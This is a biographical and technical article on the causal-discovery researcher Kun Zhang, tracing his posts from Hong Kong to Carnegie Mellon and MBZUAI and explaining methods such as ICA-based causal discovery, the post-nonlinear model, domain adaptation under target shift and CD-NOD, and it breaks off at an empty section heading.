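# Kun Zhang: career and research in causal learning

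## Who Kun Zhang is and the posts he has held

Kun Zhang is a machine learning researcher who works on causal discovery, which means inferring from data, often without experiments, which variables cause others. He is a professor in the philosophy department of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and a visiting professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He trained as an engineer and computer scientist. According to his Carnegie Mellon profile page, he is also an affiliate of the machine learning department, and his applied interests are neuroscience, computational finance and climate analysis.

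Throughout his work, Zhang has studied what can be learned about causes from data that did not come from experiments. On his page at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, where he worked until 2014, he called this a "classic question" with a long history in philosophy, statistics and economics. The usual way to establish a cause is to intervene, ideally at random, and watch what follows. Zhang told his new employer in MBZUAI's *Exciting year ahead for Zhang in Abu Dhabi* (2022) that this is "usually expensive or even impossible". For example, nobody can set the air pressure over a city. Laboratories can switch off genes, but humans have about 20,000 of them, and they affect one another, as one of his students points out in Johnson's *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon news story.

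### Why correlation leaves the direction open

Zhang's *Computational causal discovery* (2022) uses the example of atmospheric pressure and the reading on a barometer. The two rise and fall together, and their correlation is the same number in either order. If you rescale both to mean zero and variance one, the straight line that best predicts the reading from the pressure has the same slope as the one that best predicts the pressure from the reading. So the correlation alone can't show whether the pressure changes the reading or the reading changes the pressure.

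People still know that the air moves the needle, because they know what would happen if someone interfered. Turning the needle by hand would not change the air, but pumping air out of a sealed chamber would move the needle. Zhang takes his definition of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, who bases it on this idea. X causes Z if someone could intervene to change X and, under some such intervention, Z would change. An intervention on X is a manipulation that affects other variables only through X. Both men acknowledge that intervention is itself a causal notion, so the definition does not reduce causation to anything more basic, but it does specify what a causal claim predicts. Where nobody has intervened, Zhang suggests treating the variation in the data as if nature had intervened, and he describes causal discovery as "finding the footprint of unknown interventions".

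Low air pressure brings storms and also lowers the barometer reading. A causal graph is a diagram that would show this with one arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm, where an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause that can make two variables look causally linked when neither causes the other. If the records contain only barometer readings and storms, pressure is also a latent variable, one that affects the data but that nobody measured. Latent confounders are harder to deal with than measured ones because an analyst cannot correct directly for something missing from the data.

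In *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012) define X and Y as conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, Y provides no further information about X, so that p(X | Y, Z) = p(X | Z). For example, a barometer reading adds nothing to a forecast once the forecaster knows the pressure. If all the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), conditional independence can be tested by checking whether a partial correlation is zero. For other continuous data, testing is much harder, and the difficulty grows as Z includes more variables.

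A causal model is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data would single out one answer, up to named ambiguities. If air pressure is Gaussian and a barometer reading is a linear function of it plus Gaussian noise, a model in which the reading causes the pressure fits the data exactly as well as the true one, however many readings are taken. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, treat this as the textbook case of a causal direction that is not identifiable. An identifiability result depends on its assumptions, so they are the first thing to look at in any of Zhang's theorems.

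The last term, distribution shift, means a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, someone who learns to predict storms from a barometer at sea level will find that typical readings are lower on a mountain, although the barometer works as before. An analyst with the causal graph can ask which part of the system changed and which stayed the same. In the 2022 interview with MBZUAI, Zhang called the causal perspective "essential" for understanding and using such changes.

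### The posts in order

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| September 1996 to July 2001 | University of Science and Technology of China, Hefei | Bachelor's degree in automation |
| August 2001 to December 2005 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | MPhil and PhD in computer science |
| October 2008 to December 2009 | University of Helsinki and Helsinki Institute for Information Technology | Postdoctoral fellow |
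| January 2010 to February 2012 | Max Planck Institute, Tübingen | Research scientist |
| March 2012 to November 2014 | Max Planck Institute, Tübingen | Senior researcher |
| December 2014 to June 2015 | Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California | Lead scientist |
| August 2015 to June 2020 | Carnegie Mellon University | Assistant professor of philosophy |
| From July 2020 | Carnegie Mellon University | Associate professor, later professor |
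| From January 2022 | MBZUAI | Visiting associate professor, later visiting professor |

The addresses printed on his papers agree with these dates. Zhang and Hyvärinen's *Distinguishing Causes from Effects using Nonlinear Acyclic Causal Models* gives his Helsinki address and cites a web page from October 2008, the month he started there. Their identifiability paper, published in 2009 with an online copy dated 2012, gives the same address. In Tübingen he worked in the department of Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-author of the independence test by Zhang and colleagues. Gong, Zhang and colleagues' *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, a 2015 conference paper, lists him at both the Max Planck Institute and the Information Sciences Institute, where he spent his short stay in California. By 2017, Gong, Zhang and colleagues' *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*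 gave his address as Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department.

The table has a gap of almost three years after the doctorate. During that time Zhang continued to publish from the Hong Kong department with Laiwan Chan, a computer scientist there. Their 2007 conference paper, *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis with Minimal Nonlinear Distortion*, lists the department as their address. So does the longer journal version, *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2008), which they submitted in September 2007 and revised in May 2008. These addresses don't establish what post Zhang held there, if any.

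Zhang went on leave from Carnegie Mellon in January 2022. He was still on leave, and still an associate professor there, when he became acting chair of MBZUAI's machine learning department in August 2023. Johnson called him a professor on 1 October 2025, so he was promoted between those two dates. By that autumn he was again taking part in his department's affairs at Carnegie Mellon. A photograph in Johnson's story shows him on the Pittsburgh campus in September, and in October he posted a faculty vacancy with himself as one of two contacts.

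The Abu Dhabi titles are messier, partly because the university's pages overlap and several carry no date.

- On 3 January 2022 MBZUAI announced him as a visiting associate professor. He also became director of its Center for Integrative Artificial Intelligence.
- In September 2025 or soon after, MBZUAI's *Machine Learning Research Department* page gave him three titles: acting department chair, director of the center and visiting professor. The same three appear, undated, in bepress' *About Kun Zhang*.
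- An undated profile, MBZUAI's *Kun Zhang*, has him as associate department chair for research, together with the directorship and the visiting professorship.
- In a later version of MBZUAI's *Machine Learning Research Department* page, with news up to 27 July 2026, he is simply "Visiting Professor of Machine Learning".

Visiting professor is therefore the title to use now. Zhang had probably stepped down as acting chair by the summer of 2026, though the university's page still showed his name and picture beside the chair's message. The page no longer listed the center among its research centers. It is unclear when he was associate chair for research.

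In 2022, Zhang was general and program chair of the first Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning and a program chair of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

### A computer scientist in a philosophy department

Someone with Zhang's training would be unusual in most philosophy departments, but not at Carnegie Mellon, where Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed much of modern causal discovery. They set it out in the book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, first published in 1993. Philosophers had long argued over whether observed regularities could ever justify a causal claim, and the Carnegie Mellon group addressed the question with algorithms whose assumptions a critic can check. Spirtes heads the philosophy department, and the university lists Scheines as dean of the college of humanities and social sciences and as a professor of both philosophy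 and machine learning.

Their best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter and Clark. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if a test finds the two variables independent, either outright or given some of the others. Next it looks for variables A and B that have no line between them but are both joined to C. If A and B were found independent without holding C fixed, both arrows must point into C. The algorithm then adds further arrows where the opposite direction would create a loop or a pattern the tests have already ruled out.

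Suppose that a faulty spring also moves the barometer's needle. Pressure and the fault are independent of each other, but each correlates with the reading, so the algorithm draws arrows from both to the reading. With pressure, barometer and storm, the algorithm removes the line between barometer and storm because the two are independent given the pressure, but it cannot direct the remaining lines. Pressure may cause both, but a chain from barometer to pressure to storm, or the reverse, would produce the same independences. The algorithm therefore returns a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that independence tests cannot tell apart. Zhang notes that the algorithm cannot determine the direction at all when given only two variables.

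Even this depends on two assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means that the data contain no accidental independences. It fails if, say, a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by exactly as much through another, so that the two are uncorrelated even though the drug affects blood pressure. The PC algorithm also assumes that the data include every confounder. FCI, a related algorithm from the same group, drops that requirement. In Zhang's assessment, FCI's output is correct given enough data, but it usually cannot distinguish whether one variable causes another or the two merely share a hidden cause. It identifies very few pairs as clear cases of direct, unconfounded causation.

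Zhang's research starts from the causal directions that conditional independence tests leave undecided. He points out that conditional independences are only part of the information in a joint distribution. If an analyst assumes something about the form of the mechanism, for instance that it is linear with non-Gaussian noise, the rest of the distribution can reveal directions that these tests cannot, though the assumption may be false.

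That is a technical reason for him to work among philosophers. He also gave Johnson a more personal one: it is "really essential to have a philosophical view together with a strong technical background". He said pure philosophers may lack the skills to solve the problems, while technically strong researchers might "only want to polish or refine previous results". The department hires on the same principle. The vacancy that Zhang (2025) advertised in *Open Rank Faculty positions in Philosophy at CMU* was open to people with a PhD in any discipline who engaged seriously with philosophical or foundational issues. The department wanted someone whose research connected with Tetrad, its long-running causal discovery project, and with the research group CLeaR. Zhang leads CLeaR with Spirtes, Glymour and Joseph Ramsey, according to the CMU CLeaR-Aether Group.

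He began working with philosophers before he took the Pittsburgh job. While still in Tübingen, he became co-investigator on a Hong Kong grant led by the philosopher Jiji Zhang, who has written with Spirtes on the faithfulness assumption. Lingnan University's grant record, *Philosophical Implications of Recent Advances in Causal Modeling*, lists an award of HK$358,500 from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council, running from 1 August 2013 to 31 January 2016. In the first week of the grant, the two Zhangs and Schölkopf held a workshop in Vals, Switzerland, on how different disciplines approach causality. By the time the grant ended, Kun Zhang had moved to California and then to Carnegie Mellon.

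## From separating mixed signals to telling cause from effect: Hong Kong and Helsinki

Zhang wrote his doctoral thesis on independent component analysis (ICA), a method that recovers independent source signals from observed mixtures. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) introduces it with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, written x = As, where s holds the voices, x the recordings and A the unknown weights. ICA searches for a matrix W that makes the outputs y = Wx as independent of one another as possible.

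This works if there are at least as many recordings as voices, the voices reach the microphones in different proportions, and at most one source is Gaussian. ICA then returns the sources, though in no particular order and at an arbitrary volume. After some preprocessing, ICA only has to find a rotation, which it can't fully do if more than one source is Gaussian. Two independent uniform signals, plotted against each other, fill a square whose corners show how far the mixing has turned it. Two independent Gaussian signals form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle.

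The last application in Zhang's thesis, *Extensions of independent component analysis: Towards applications* (2005), was finance. Economists use GARCH models to describe volatility that comes in bursts. They treat each day's return as an independent random shock multiplied by a volatility that depends on earlier days. Zhang showed that estimating a GARCH model is a nonlinear ICA problem. The shocks are the sources, and the returns are nonlinear mixtures of them because yesterday's shock changes today's volatility.

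The library record of the thesis lists no supervisor, so it does not confirm that Laiwan Chan, Zhang's regular co-author in Hong Kong, supervised it. The record also does not show whether the thesis deals with causality. *Extensions of ICA for Causality Discovery in the Hong Kong Stock Market* (2006), which Zhang wrote with Chan, came a year later and is the earliest causal work that he later cites as his own.

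### Reading causal arrows off an ICA result

Also in 2006, Shimizu, Hoyer, Hyvärinen and Kerminen published LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which made ICA usable for causal discovery. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise, and that no chain of causes leads back to its starting point. The noise terms must be independent of one another, and at most one may be Gaussian.

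A two-variable example shows why non-Gaussian noise helps tell cause from effect. Let X and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + E, so that X causes Y. A line fitted in the true direction leaves E as the residual, and E has the same spread whatever X is. In the backward direction, the best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2. When Y is 0, X can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the prediction may be off by as much as 1. When Y is 2, X must be 1 and the prediction is exactly right. The backward residual is uncorrelated with Y, but its spread depends on Y, so the two are not independent. If X and E were Gaussian, the backward residual would also be independent of Y, which is why the Gaussian barometer data fitted both directions.

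For more variables, LiNGAM collects the causal weights in a matrix B and writes x = Bx + e. Rearranging gives e = (I − B)x, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This has the same form as the ICA equation y = Wx, with the noise terms as the sources. ICA can therefore estimate I − B, but not the order or scale of its rows.

A set of lecture slides by Zhang, in *Causal Discovery Based on Linear, Non-Gaussian Models*, shows how to undo both problems, using this example:

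- X2 = E2
- X3 = 0.5 X2 + E3
- X1 = −0.2 X2 + 0.3 X3 + E1

Suppose ICA returns three rows of weights on (X1, X2, X3): (0, −1, 2), (10, 2, −3) and (0, 3, 0). The rows must be ordered so that the diagonal contains no zeros. Only (10, 2, −3) has a nonzero weight on X1, so it must be the row for X1. Of the other two, only (0, −1, 2) has a nonzero weight on X3, so it must be the row for X3, which leaves (0, 3, 0) for X2. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry and subtracting the resulting matrix from I gives B.

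| Row for | Reordered | Divided by diagonal entry | Row of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | (10, 2, −3) | (1, 0.2, −0.3) | (0, −0.2, 0.3) |
| X2 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| X3 | (0, −1, 2) | (0, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0) |

The last column contains the original model. X2 has no causes, X2 affects X3 with weight 0.5, and both affect X1.

In this example X2 lowers X1 directly by 0.2 but raises it by 0.15 through X3. If the direct weight were −0.15, the two routes would cancel and faithfulness would fail, as with the blood pressure drug. LiNGAM does not assume faithfulness and would still find the arrow from X2 to X1, because it estimates each weight separately.

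The method needs the data to include every confounder, because a hidden common cause adds a source without adding a recording. Feedback loops are also a problem, because they allow more than one valid ordering of the rows. Zhang tells his students that hidden common causes and feedback loops both occur very often.

### When the mixing is not quite linear

LiNGAM also requires linear relations. If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify the true sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown in 1999 that nonlinear ICA always has solutions and that they are far from unique. Zhang and Chan describe how easily false solutions arise. Two independent signals stay independent when each is transformed by its own nonlinear function. Transforming each signal to be Gaussian and then rotating the pair also produces two independent signals, but each is a mixture of both originals.

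Zhang and Chan proposed the minimal nonlinear distortion principle, which chooses, among all the solutions with independent outputs, the one whose mixing is closest to linear. Their algorithm minimises I(y) + λR, where I(y) is the mutual information between the outputs, which is zero when they are independent, and R is the mean squared gap between the estimated mixing and the best-fitting linear one. The weight λ typically falls from 5 to 0.01, so the solution is almost linear at first and becomes more nonlinear later if the data require it.

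The argument for the principle is that nonlinearity in natural signals is often mild. Where it is strong, the solution closest to linear may well be wrong. The paper presents the principle as prior information that suits some problems, and adds that more precise knowledge of the mixing would work better. Zhang later worked on other ways to make nonlinear ICA identifiable.

For causal discovery, they wrote the noise as e = Wx + h(x), where a small neural network supplies the nonlinear part h. The algorithm keeps h weak, pushes small entries of W towards zero, and then infers the causal directions from W alone, as in LiNGAM. They tested it on simulated data with 8 variables and 1,000 samples, in 100 trials at each of two levels of distortion. Distortion was measured as the variance of the nonlinear part divided by that of the linear part. A trial failed if W did not fit the LiNGAM pattern within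 800 iterations.

| Distortion | Method | Trials failed | True edges found | Large edges found | Spurious edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Nonlinear ICA with minimal distortion | 3% | 88% | 99% | 7% |
| 0.01 | Linear ICA | 41% | 67% | 79% | 4% |
| 0.03 | Nonlinear ICA with minimal distortion | 1% | 79% | 92% | 9% |
| 0.03 | Linear ICA | 54% | 52% | 58% | 4% |

The percentages for edges cover only the trials that succeeded, so they understate how badly linear ICA did. A distortion of 1% was enough to spoil its results. But the distortion penalty contributed little to the nonlinear method, which still found 87% of the edges at the lower distortion with λ set to zero, against 88% with the penalty. Zhang and Chan explain that starting from the linear ICA solution already keeps the result close to linear. The test also favored their method, because they generated the data with a linear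 part plus a small neural network, much like the model they then fitted.

### Fourteen Hong Kong stocks

Zhang and Chan then applied the method to the stocks of 14 large companies, using 1,331 daily returns for each from January 2000 to June 2005. Nearly all the companies were in the Hang Seng Index throughout that period. Zhang and Chan looked for influence within the same day because they expected an efficient market to absorb news at once. Standard tests for influence from one day to the next had found very little.

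Linear ICA did not produce a causal order. When the variables are in causal order, all the weights in B lie below the diagonal (the LiNGAM pattern), but here 24% of the total squared weight lay above it. A heavy penalty on small weights could force this pattern, but the outputs were then no longer independent. The nonlinear version reached the pattern after 195 passes through the data.

In the resulting graph, an arrow runs from Hang Seng Bank to HSBC, which owned about 60% of it, and another from Hutchison to Cheung Kong, which held about 50%. The authors concluded that a subsidiary's returns tend to drive its owner's, which is plausible because the subsidiary's value is part of the owner's. The three utilities were linked to one another, the two big banks influenced many other stocks, and property companies had many incoming arrows but few outgoing ones.

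The study is weak evidence for any of these arrows, although Zhang and Chan wrote in their abstract that the method "successfully discovered" the causal relations. Before giving their results, they warned that causal relations among the stocks were probably very hard to discover, because financial data are somewhat unstable over time, nobody knows the mechanism that generates them, and there may be many confounders. An interest rate decision, for instance, can move banks and property companies on the same day.

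The fit to LiNGAM does not confirm the graph either, because the algorithm stopped training as soon as W fitted the pattern. The graph also ignores the nonlinear part, whose variance was below 8% of the output's variance for 13 of the 14 outputs but 21% for the other. In later lecture slides, Zhang notes that one stock affects another within a minute or two, and he uses daily returns as an example of data in which such fast influences can show up as feedback loops. LiNGAM assumes there are no such loops, which is another reason to doubt the graph, although the same slides still present it as an application.

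### The post-nonlinear causal model

In Helsinki, Zhang worked with Aapo Hyvärinen, a leading ICA researcher whose work he had been building on for years. Hyvärinen was a co-author of LiNGAM and had handled the paper on minimal nonlinear distortion as its editor at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In the stock study, Zhang had kept the nonlinear part small so that he could ignore it, but he and Hyvärinen now included it in the causal model.

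In their post-nonlinear causal model, y = f2(f1(x) + n), where x is the cause, y the effect and n noise that is independent of x. In a barometer, for example, f1 describes how air pressure bends the metal capsule inside, n stands for random disturbances to the mechanism, and f2 describes a dial with unevenly spaced marks. The function f1 need not be invertible, but f2 must be, so the dial can't give the same reading for two positions of the mechanism.

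The model covers several simpler ones. Without f2, it becomes the additive noise model, which Hoyer and colleagues were developing at the same time. If f1 is also a straight line, it becomes the linear model. It also covers noise that multiplies the cause, because for positive numbers x · n equals exp(log x + log n). Zhang and Hyvärinen write in *Nonlinear Functional Causal Models for Distinguishing Cause from Effect* (2016) that Zhang and Chan had already proposed a narrower version in their 2006 stock paper, in which f1 must also be invertible.

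The functions must be restricted in some way. If y could be any function of x and noise, we could always construct a noise term independent of x. We could also do the same in the opposite direction, with noise independent of y, so every pair of variables would fit the model in both directions.

To find the direction, Zhang and Hyvärinen proceed as follows:

1. Suppose that x causes y. The noise must then equal f2⁻¹(y) − f1(x), where f2⁻¹ undoes f2.
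2. Train two small neural networks to stand in for f2⁻¹ and f1, adjusting them until the estimated noise shares as little information with x as possible.
3. Test whether the estimated noise is independent of x.
4. Swap x and y and repeat.

If only one direction passes the test, they choose it. If both pass, they cannot tell cause from effect with this model. If neither does, the two variables have no causal relation of this form, perhaps because a confounder connects them. Passing means only that the test detected no dependence, so with little data a wrong direction can pass.

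This is useful only if the model normally fails to fit in the wrong direction. In their 2008 workshop paper, Zhang and Hyvärinen argued that it does fail when both functions are invertible and at most one of f1(x) and the noise is Gaussian. They based this on a theorem by Achard and Jutten about separating post-nonlinear mixtures. A year later, Zhang and Hyvärinen found counterexamples to the theorem and corrected their result.

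The 2009 proof starts by assuming that the model fits in both directions. This leads to a differential equation connecting the distribution of the noise, the distribution of the cause and the functions. If the functions and densities are smooth and the noise can take any value, the equation has solutions in only five situations. The best known is the linear Gaussian case. In the other four, the noise belongs to one of two families of distributions built from exponentials, and the cause and the functions have to match it closely. In every other situation the direction is identifiable, including whenever f1 is not invertible, for example if the effect first rises and then falls as the cause increases.

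To illustrate one of the new exceptions, they drew 2,000 samples from a model in which neither the cause nor the noise was Gaussian. Both directions passed the independence test, as the theorem predicts. The exceptions require such exact matching that they will rarely occur in real data. Near-exceptions may be a bigger problem in practice, because the wrong direction then violates independence only slightly, and the test may miss this in a finite sample.

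The same paper extends the method to more than two variables. Trying every possible graph soon becomes impractical, so the extended method first uses conditional independence tests, as the PC algorithm does, to narrow the choice to a Markov equivalence class. It then fits the post-nonlinear model to each graph in the class and keeps those in which each variable's noise is independent of that variable's direct causes.

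One difficulty remains, which they acknowledged in 2016. If X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, the overall relation between X1 and X3 may not follow the post-nonlinear model, even when both steps do. Someone who has not measured X2 could therefore miss that X1 indirectly causes X3.

### From eight pairs to a hundred

The first public test came at a causality challenge in 2008. *Distinguishing between cause and effect* (Mooij and Janzing, 2010) describes the eight data sets, each with two variables, one of which causes the other. The participants did not know which was the cause. The organisers used common sense to decide the right answers, and they acknowledged that hidden common causes might explain part of the dependence in the data.

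Zhang and Hyvärinen got all eight directions right, which had a 1 in 256 chance of happening by guessing, and they reported that their results were clearly the best. Some of the individual decisions were less certain. They marked the direction for the fourth pair as not significant. For the eighth, the estimated noise barely passed the independence test in the correct direction, with a statistic equal to the threshold at the reported precision, but it failed by a wide margin in the opposite direction. They chose some starting functions after looking at the plots, but choosing them automatically gave the same answers.

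Eight pairs are too few to show how often a method is right. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) expanded the collection to 100 pairs, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, drawn from 37 data sets. They used the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers and gave less weight to pairs from the same data set.

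They discuss the post-nonlinear model but did not test it in their benchmark, which compared 37 variants from two other families of methods. One family uses the additive noise model. The other, information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), assumes almost no noise and checks for a match between the shape of the function and the distribution of the effect. The original additive noise method was among the best overall, with 63% of directions correct, give or take 10 points, where guessing would give 50%. The IGCI results varied with details of the implementation in ways they could not fully explain. They concluded that the benchmark was too small for significant conclusions about any of the methods. After correction for the number of methods, an accuracy of 65% would have needed about 120 independent pairs to be significant, and their data were equivalent to only 37.

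The best figures for the post-nonlinear model come from Zhang's own group. In their 2016 chapter, Zhang and Hyvärinen report a comparison on 77 pairs, using at most 500 data points from each.

| Method | Correct directions |
|---|---|
| Post-nonlinear, original neural network version | 70% |
| Post-nonlinear, newer version assuming Gaussian noise | 67% |
| Post-nonlinear, newer version with flexible noise | 76% |
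| Additive noise model | 63% |
| Gaussian process method (GPI) | 72% |
| IGCI | 73% |

The version that had scored eight out of eight was right about 70% of the time on the larger set. That is probably better than chance, but too unreliable to trust for any single pair. The comparison gives some support for allowing for distorted measurements, since all three post-nonlinear versions beat the additive noise model. It doesn't establish that the post-nonlinear model is the best available. Its best version and IGCI differed by only two or three pairs out of 77, and IGCI's results were erratic in the benchmark by Mooij and colleagues.

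## Learning when the data change: Tübingen and Carnegie Mellon

The methods Zhang brought from Helsinki assume that all the data come from one unchanging distribution. In Tübingen he began to study what to do when the distribution changes, and what use causal knowledge is when the only goal is prediction.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), by Bernhard Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters, Eleni Sgouritsa, Zhang and Joris Mooij, sets out the idea behind most of this work. It assumes that the process that produces a cause carries no information about the process that turns the cause into its effect. For example, the weather determines how often air pressure is low, and the metal capsule in a barometer determines what the dial shows at a given pressure. Weather records would contain no information about the capsule, and replacing the capsule would not change the weather.

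In symbols, P(cause) and P(effect | cause) are unrelated, but P(effect) and P(cause | effect) usually carry information about each other. For example, how often the dial shows a low reading depends on both the weather and the capsule, and so does the pressure one should infer from a low reading.

### When unlabelled data help

This leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled examples improve the program's estimate of P(X), where X is the input, but predicting the label Y requires P(Y | X). If X causes Y, P(X) describes the cause and P(Y | X) the mechanism, so knowing more about P(X) does not help the program estimate P(Y | X). If Y causes X, P(X) may well contain information about P(Y | X).

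Schölkopf and colleagues call the second case anticausal prediction, and it is common. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so a program that reads handwriting infers a cause from its effect. Images of the same digit tend to resemble one another and form clusters. The program can use unlabelled images to find these clusters, and then needs only a few labels to identify which digit each cluster represents.

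To check the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the data sets from three earlier studies by whether the inputs were mainly causes of the label, then reanalysed the results. They grouped inputs that were effects of the label with inputs that shared a hidden cause with it.

- On eight benchmark data sets, the unlabelled data did not significantly help in the only causal one, but they did help in most of the others.
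- On 26 further classification data sets, they looked at self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples itself and then learns from them. It did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal sets, but it helped on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.
- On 31 regression data sets, where the label is a number, the error fell in all seven anticausal sets (p = 0.0156). It usually changed little in the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

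All three results agree, but the evidence is thin. The classification studies included only four causal data sets, and the authors describe their sorting as subjective. A p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest their test can give with seven data sets, so it shows only that all seven improved. The high p-value for the causal sets does not establish that unlabelled data were useless there, since a test on nine data sets could easily miss a small benefit.

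In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the paper first appeared, gave it an honourable mention in its Test of Time award. ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022) lists a paper on poisoning attacks as the winner and a Google paper on learning features from unlabelled images as the other honourable mention. Schölkopf and Janzing held posts at Amazon by then, according to Amazon Science's *Honorable mention to Amazon researchers for ICML test of time award*.

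### Target shift and conditional shift

Zhang next applied this reasoning to domain adaptation, the task of adjusting a predictor to a new setting where labelled examples are scarce or absent. With Schölkopf, Krikamol Muandet and Zhikun Wang, he wrote *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). The paper deals mainly with cases where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes a test result.

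In target shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. Here is an invented example. A test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it is positive for 90% of sick people and negative for 90% of healthy ones. A clinic develops its rules when 10% of its patients are sick, and later the figure rises to 30%. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | 10% sick | 30% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients who test positive | 90 | 270 |
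| Healthy patients who test positive | 90 | 70 |
| All positive results | 180 | 340 |
| Share of positives who are sick | 50% | 79% |

The test works as before, but a rule learned from the old records would give a 50% chance of disease after a positive result, when the chance is now 79%.

The clinic can correct this without diagnosing any of the new patients. If p is the new share of sick patients, the share of positive tests is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Since 34% of the tests are positive, p must be 0.3. The clinic can then reuse its old records, counting each sick patient three times (0.3/0.1) and each healthy one about 0.78 times (0.7/0.9). Zhang and his co-authors used this method, called importance reweighting, to correct for target shift.

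In conditional shift, P(Y) stays the same but P(X | Y) changes. Suppose the share of patients who are sick is still 10%, but a faulty batch of tests has cut the specificity to about 72%. Again 34% of tests are positive, but only 26% of the patients who test positive are sick. The clinic can't tell from the test results alone which of the two changes happened.

Conditional shift therefore requires a further assumption about how P(X | Y) can change. The 2013 paper allows location-scale changes, in which the measurements for each class shift up or down and spread out or contract. For example, a blood analyser might start to read 5% too high. With this restriction, the change can be identifiable, and the analyst can transform the old measurements to match the new ones. The paper also covers generalized target shift, in which P(Y) and P(X | Y) both change. Zhang and his co-authors rely on background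 knowledge to decide which of the three cases applies.

After moving to Carnegie Mellon, Zhang helped relax the location-scale restriction. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, looked for combinations of the inputs whose distribution for each label stays the same, or can be made to match, across settings. They also point out that, as follows from the 2012 paper, unlabelled inputs can hardly help to correct the predictor if X causes Y and the mechanism P(Y | X) changes, because P(X) contains no information about the mechanism.

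### Using changes to find causes

In all this work, the causal direction was known and the question was how the data might change. At Carnegie Mellon, Zhang and Biwei Huang, who worked in the same department, also used changes in the data to find the causal direction.

The methods Zhang had used before can fail when the data change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give an example with two data sets in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*. In one, the effect is 0.3 times the cause plus noise, and in the other it is 0.7 times the cause plus noise. Within each set, the residual is independent of the cause, as LiNGAM requires. But if the sets are merged and fitted with a single line, the residual depends on the cause, so even the correct direction fails the independence test.

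Their method, CD-NOD, extends the PC algorithm by adding a variable, C, that records the time or place of each data point. It applies the PC algorithm's line-deletion step to all the variables, including C. A variable that keeps its line to C has a mechanism that changes, and CD-NOD uses these changes to direct the remaining lines.

For example, suppose a barometer is carried between sea level and a mountain, and C is the place. Pressure differs between the two places, so the line between C and pressure stays. The reading differs too, but only because the pressure does. Once the pressure is known, the place gives no further information about the reading, so the line between C and the reading is removed. An arrow from reading to pressure would make place and reading independent causes of pressure, but the reading varies with the place. The arrow must therefore run from pressure to reading.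 The PC algorithm could not have found this direction from pressure and reading alone.

Finding the causal direction is harder if both mechanisms change, for example if stations at many altitudes also use different makes of barometer. CD-NOD then relies on the idea from 2012. In the true direction, P(pressure) changes with altitude and P(reading | pressure) changes with the make, and the two changes are unrelated. In the reverse direction, P(reading) and P(pressure | reading) both depend on altitude and make, so they tend to change together. The algorithm measures the dependence between the changes in each direction and chooses the direction where it is weaker. This requires data from many places or times, because two stations are too few to show whether two changes are related.

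CD-NOD needs a test that can detect almost any kind of dependence. A mechanism that strengthens until June and then weakens may have no correlation with the date, so a test based on partial correlations could miss the change. Huang and colleagues used the kernel-based conditional independence test that Zhang had developed in Tübingen in 2011.

That test uses the fact that if X and Y are independent given Z, then no function of X is correlated with any function of Y once the part that Z predicts has been removed from both. Zhang and colleagues check a very large family of functions with kernels, which measure how similar two data points are. They arrange the similarities between all pairs of points in matrices, remove what Z explains and calculate a single number from what remains. They worked out how that number varies when X and Y are conditionally independent, so an analyst can tell when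 it is too large to be due to chance. In their experiments the test was faster and more accurate than existing ones. But the matrices grow with the square of the sample size, so with 10,000 data points each matrix has 100 million entries.

Unlike LiNGAM or the post-nonlinear model, CD-NOD makes no assumption about the shape of the causal relations. But it does assume faithfulness and that the way the data were collected did not favour some cases over others. It also tolerates only confounders that are fixed within each place or vary smoothly over time, which might include an economic policy that affects many stocks for months but not a rumour that moves two of them on a single morning. Zhang and Chan had doubted their own stock graph partly because of instability over time, which CD-NOD uses as evidence about causal structure. Huang and colleagues tried the method on brain scans and on Hong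 Kong and US stocks, though there is still no agreed causal graph of the stock market to compare the results with.

### Predicting in a new setting

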